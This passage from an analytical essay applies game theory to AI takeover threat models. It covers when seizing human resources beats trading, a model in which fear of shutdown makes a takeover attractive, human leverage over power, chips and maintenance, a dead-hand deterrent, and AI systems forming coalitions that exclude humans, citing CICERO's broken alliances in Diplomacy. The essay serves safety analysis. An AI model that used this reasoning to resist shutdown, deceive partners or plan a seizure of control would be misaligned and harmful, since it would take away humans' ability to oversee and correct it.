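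An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it may run short of computer chips. If repairing a server would use a chip for an hour, and the chip could do other work worth 10 in that hour, the AI gains by paying a person anything less than 10 for the repair. Salib and Goldstein point out that this could remain true however capable the AI became, as long as it always had valuable uses for more chips and people did not need chips to live.

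Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from an exchange, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Suppose an AI will pay a person up to 10 for a repair, because doing the repair itself would take an hour on a chip, and that hour is worth 10. The person needs 2 to live on during the repair. If better software lets the AI do the repair in a tenth of the time, it will pay at most 1. If the value of an hour on a chip also rises to 100, the AI will again pay up to 10. But if AI companies' demand for land and electricity has raised the person's cost of living from 2 to 12, the person can't survive on that wage, even though both sides still gain from the trade.

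Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. They write that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They are more hopeful about an AI short of chips. But such an AI would want to build more chip factories, and more power stations to run the chips, so a shortage of chips could become a shortage of energy.

People could also live on what they own, by selling or renting land and power stations to AI systems. Their safety would then depend on the AI respecting their ownership. If trade with humans is worth 5 a year to the AI, all future trade is worth about 100 to it at an interest rate of 5 per cent. If humans own resources worth 1,000 to the AI, seizing everything is more profitable than trading unless the seizure would cost it more than 900. The principle of comparative advantage does not account for seizure, because it assumes that both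 parties keep what they have if they do not trade.

An AI that needed human workers might not have to pay them, because being needed gives workers leverage only if they can refuse to work. After conquering Mexico, the Spaniards needed Indigenous labour and took much of it by force.

### When fear of shutdown leads to a takeover

An AI might attack even if it had no use for human resources. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a system that earns a reward in every period until humans shut it down. It can accept a one-time loss to take control, after which it is safe from shutdown. A takeover is more attractive if the system values future rewards highly, if humans are likely to shut it down, and if it loses little by taking over.

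The results depend heavily on all of these. A system that values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the one before, and faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period, would give up to 49 periods' reward to remove that risk. A less patient system, which values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, would give up fewer than four, even with a 10 per cent risk. If the patient system's risk fell to 0.1 per cent, it would give up no more than eight. With no risk at all, it would not take over even if that required no other sacrifice, because it would lose a period's reward while doing so. In this model, humans' power to shut the system down protects them, but it is also the system's only reason to attack them.

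Saklakov then lets humans respond. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over and humans know it, their best option is to shut it down first, so peace is unstable. Peace can last only if the AI would be worse off after a takeover and humans can see this. Saklakov looks mainly to alignment to meet these conditions, but adds that strong outside controls could also meet them.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which favours conflict. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the patient system facing a 1 per cent risk would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success before it tried, even if the attempt had no other downside. Saklakov's conclusion that a capable, far-sighted AI will turn to confrontation by default is therefore too general. It holds for a system nearly certain to win, but humans can deter a weaker one by denial, meaning by lowering its chance of success, without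 having to persuade it that they will never switch it off.

### The case for a settlement

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company Mechanize, thinks a negotiated settlement is more likely than a war. He argues that parties with conflicting goals usually compromise because fighting is wasteful, and that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive or overthrow people. The settlement need not be bad for humans in absolute terms. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, 2 per cent of it would be twice what humanity has now.

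Critics reply that a sufficiently advanced AI might win a war without suffering heavy damage, so war might not be wasteful for it. It could also accept a settlement while weak and break it later. Much of this disagreement is about timing. If AI systems gain power slowly within an economy that still needs people, cooperation benefits them for many years. If one system pulls ahead within months, it may never depend on people enough for a settlement to be worth keeping.

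The economist Robin Hanson argues that even powerful AI systems might keep their promises, because they would need law and property to deal peacefully with each other, and seizing human property would weaken a system they all relied on. This is plausible where taking from one owner makes every other owner feel less safe. But AI systems could agree to respect only each other's property, since the difference between humans and machines is the kind of conspicuous line that Schelling described. Colonial settlers similarly enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

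### What humans could withhold or destroy

Whether a settlement lasts depends on what the AI would still lose without human cooperation. At present it would lose nearly everything, since people run the power stations, build the chips and repair the data centres. Companies can still switch their systems off, as Anthropic did with Mythos in June 2026. But Mythos did not resist, and Anthropic controlled the computers it ran on. Nobody could switch off an open-source model or a stolen copy in the same way.

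The table gives rough estimates of how soon an AI would feel the loss of each thing that humans provide.

| What humans provide | How soon its loss would hurt the AI | What would make humans replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hours or days, once backup power ran out | Machines that can run power stations and supply their fuel |
| Physical maintenance | Weeks or months | Robots that can repair data centres and each other |
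| New chips | Years, since existing chips keep working | Chip factories and suppliers that need no people |
| Research and office work | Slowly, and less each year | AI systems that already do much of this work |

Electricity is the quickest resource to withhold from an AI, but hospitals and water systems use the same grids. A long blackout might do more harm to humans than to an AI with its own generators.

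Chips are the hardest of the four to replace, because their supply chain includes specialised machines made by only a few firms. American technology companies' investments in 2026 indicate how much physical construction AI still requires. But a halt in supply works slowly, as does an embargo on a superpower. Even if a tenth of the chips failed every year, a threefold yearly improvement in software would still raise effective computing power 2.7-fold each year.

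Maintenance may give humans leverage for longer than intellectual work does. Salib and Goldstein write that people are still far better than robots at handling objects in messy surroundings, and that robots may remain poor substitutes for human hands in some delicate tasks. Their evidence is fairly weak, mostly reports from 2022 and 2024 about robots that fold laundry slowly. They do not expect the general human advantage in physical work to last very long.

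This leverage might end suddenly. If a thousand kinds of job are all necessary to keep data centres running, an AI that can do 999 of them still needs people, perhaps almost as much as before. When it learns the last one, their leverage disappears. The decline would be more gradual if the AI could run a smaller operation by itself, much as the American government kept a reduced service going during the air-traffic controllers' strike. The AI would then only have to survive until it had built replacements for the people who refused to help.

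Salib and Goldstein's game treats humans as a single player, but a refusal to work for the AI would have to be nearly unanimous. If 100,000 people have the skills to maintain an AI's computers and it needs 1,000 of them, a strike fails unless more than 99 per cent take part. The AI could offer very high wages or new medicines to those who kept working, and some might not know who was employing them. Each technician would also be tempted to free ride by working while others went on strike.

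Humans could also threaten to destroy what the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically wreck valuable resources after a successful takeover. In Goldstein's model, this raises the share that a war destroys. If the AI is 99 per cent certain to win but half of everything would be lost, it expects only 49.5 per cent of the original total from fighting, so humans could get as much as half in a settlement instead of 2 per cent. The threat is also easier to believe because nobody has to choose destruction at the last moment. But the system could go off by mistake, and an AI capable of defeating humanity might be able to disable it first.

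### Several AI systems of unequal strength

The discussion so far has treated the AI as a single actor, but several companies and countries are building advanced systems, which may differ in strength and goals. Many people hope these systems would keep one another in check. Weaker systems have reason to fear a stronger one that could replace them, just as the less accurate players in the n-person duel often aim at the most accurate one. Humans could use the weaker systems to watch the strongest or help restrain it. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together. He cites Schelling's example of twenty people who fail to overpower a man with six bullets because they cannot coordinate.

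AI systems might instead settle their differences with each other and leave humans out. Goldstein describes how they might learn to cooperate, first by going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then by pooling money, funding research and setting up their own police. Copies of a single system may share goals and need little negotiation. Salib and Goldstein want to deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, because large numbers of cooperating copies could remove the incentives for peace that trade creates. They would also deny AI systems a right to improve themselves and a general right to privacy, because privacy would let them develop new abilities in secret.

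Humans' share depends heavily on how strength is divided among the AI systems. Suppose there are three systems, humans have 4 per cent of the total strength, and any group with more than half can take everything. The table gives humans' share under the Shapley value.

| Strength of the three AI systems | Who can win | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 22, 19 | The strongest system alone | 0 |
| 49, 25, 22 | The strongest with any partner, or the other three parties together | 0.17 |
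| 36, 32, 28 | Any two AI systems | 0 |

Humans do best when the strongest AI system falls just short of a majority and even a weak partner can supply the rest. They get nothing when one system dominates. They also get nothing when the three AI systems are nearly equal, because any two can then win without them. A balance of power among AI systems therefore protects humans only if some of those systems need human support to maintain it.

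The share of 0.17 is also an average over all the ways a winning group could form. In practice, the strongest system would choose its partner, and might find another AI easier to deal with. Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, or change their own code to bind themselves to a bargain. Humans cannot make themselves trustworthy this way, and they cannot yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its internal workings. If this made agreements between AI systems much easier to enforce than agreements with humans, it would remove one of the main obstacles to a coalition that excludes humans.

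A weaker AI has a reason to hesitate before joining such a coalition, because once humans have lost, it faces the stronger system alone, as Tlaxcala faced Spain after the fall of Tenochtitlan. In the middle case it could instead join humans and the other weaker system, but all three would have to stay allied. Humans would be more attractive allies if they could promise not to shut it down afterwards, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights might help make that promise believable. Saklakov is more pessimistic. He conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into a conflict, but he offers no proof for the case of several systems.

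The board game Diplomacy provides some evidence about how an AI behaves when it has to form coalitions. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered an AI called CICERO in 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Salib and Goldstein attribute its success partly to its skill at drawing people into alliances that it later broke.

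The players in Diplomacy start with forces of similar size, so CICERO's success came from skill rather than greater resources. Its success shows that an AI can win people's cooperation and exploit it, which is how a stronger party divides its opponents. But each game had only one AI, so the experiment cannot show whether several AIs would have combined against the human players. Nobody's survival depended on the outcome, either. Games between language models of unequal ability could test which partners the models choose, but a model that keeps its agreements in a short game might still break them to gain permanent control.
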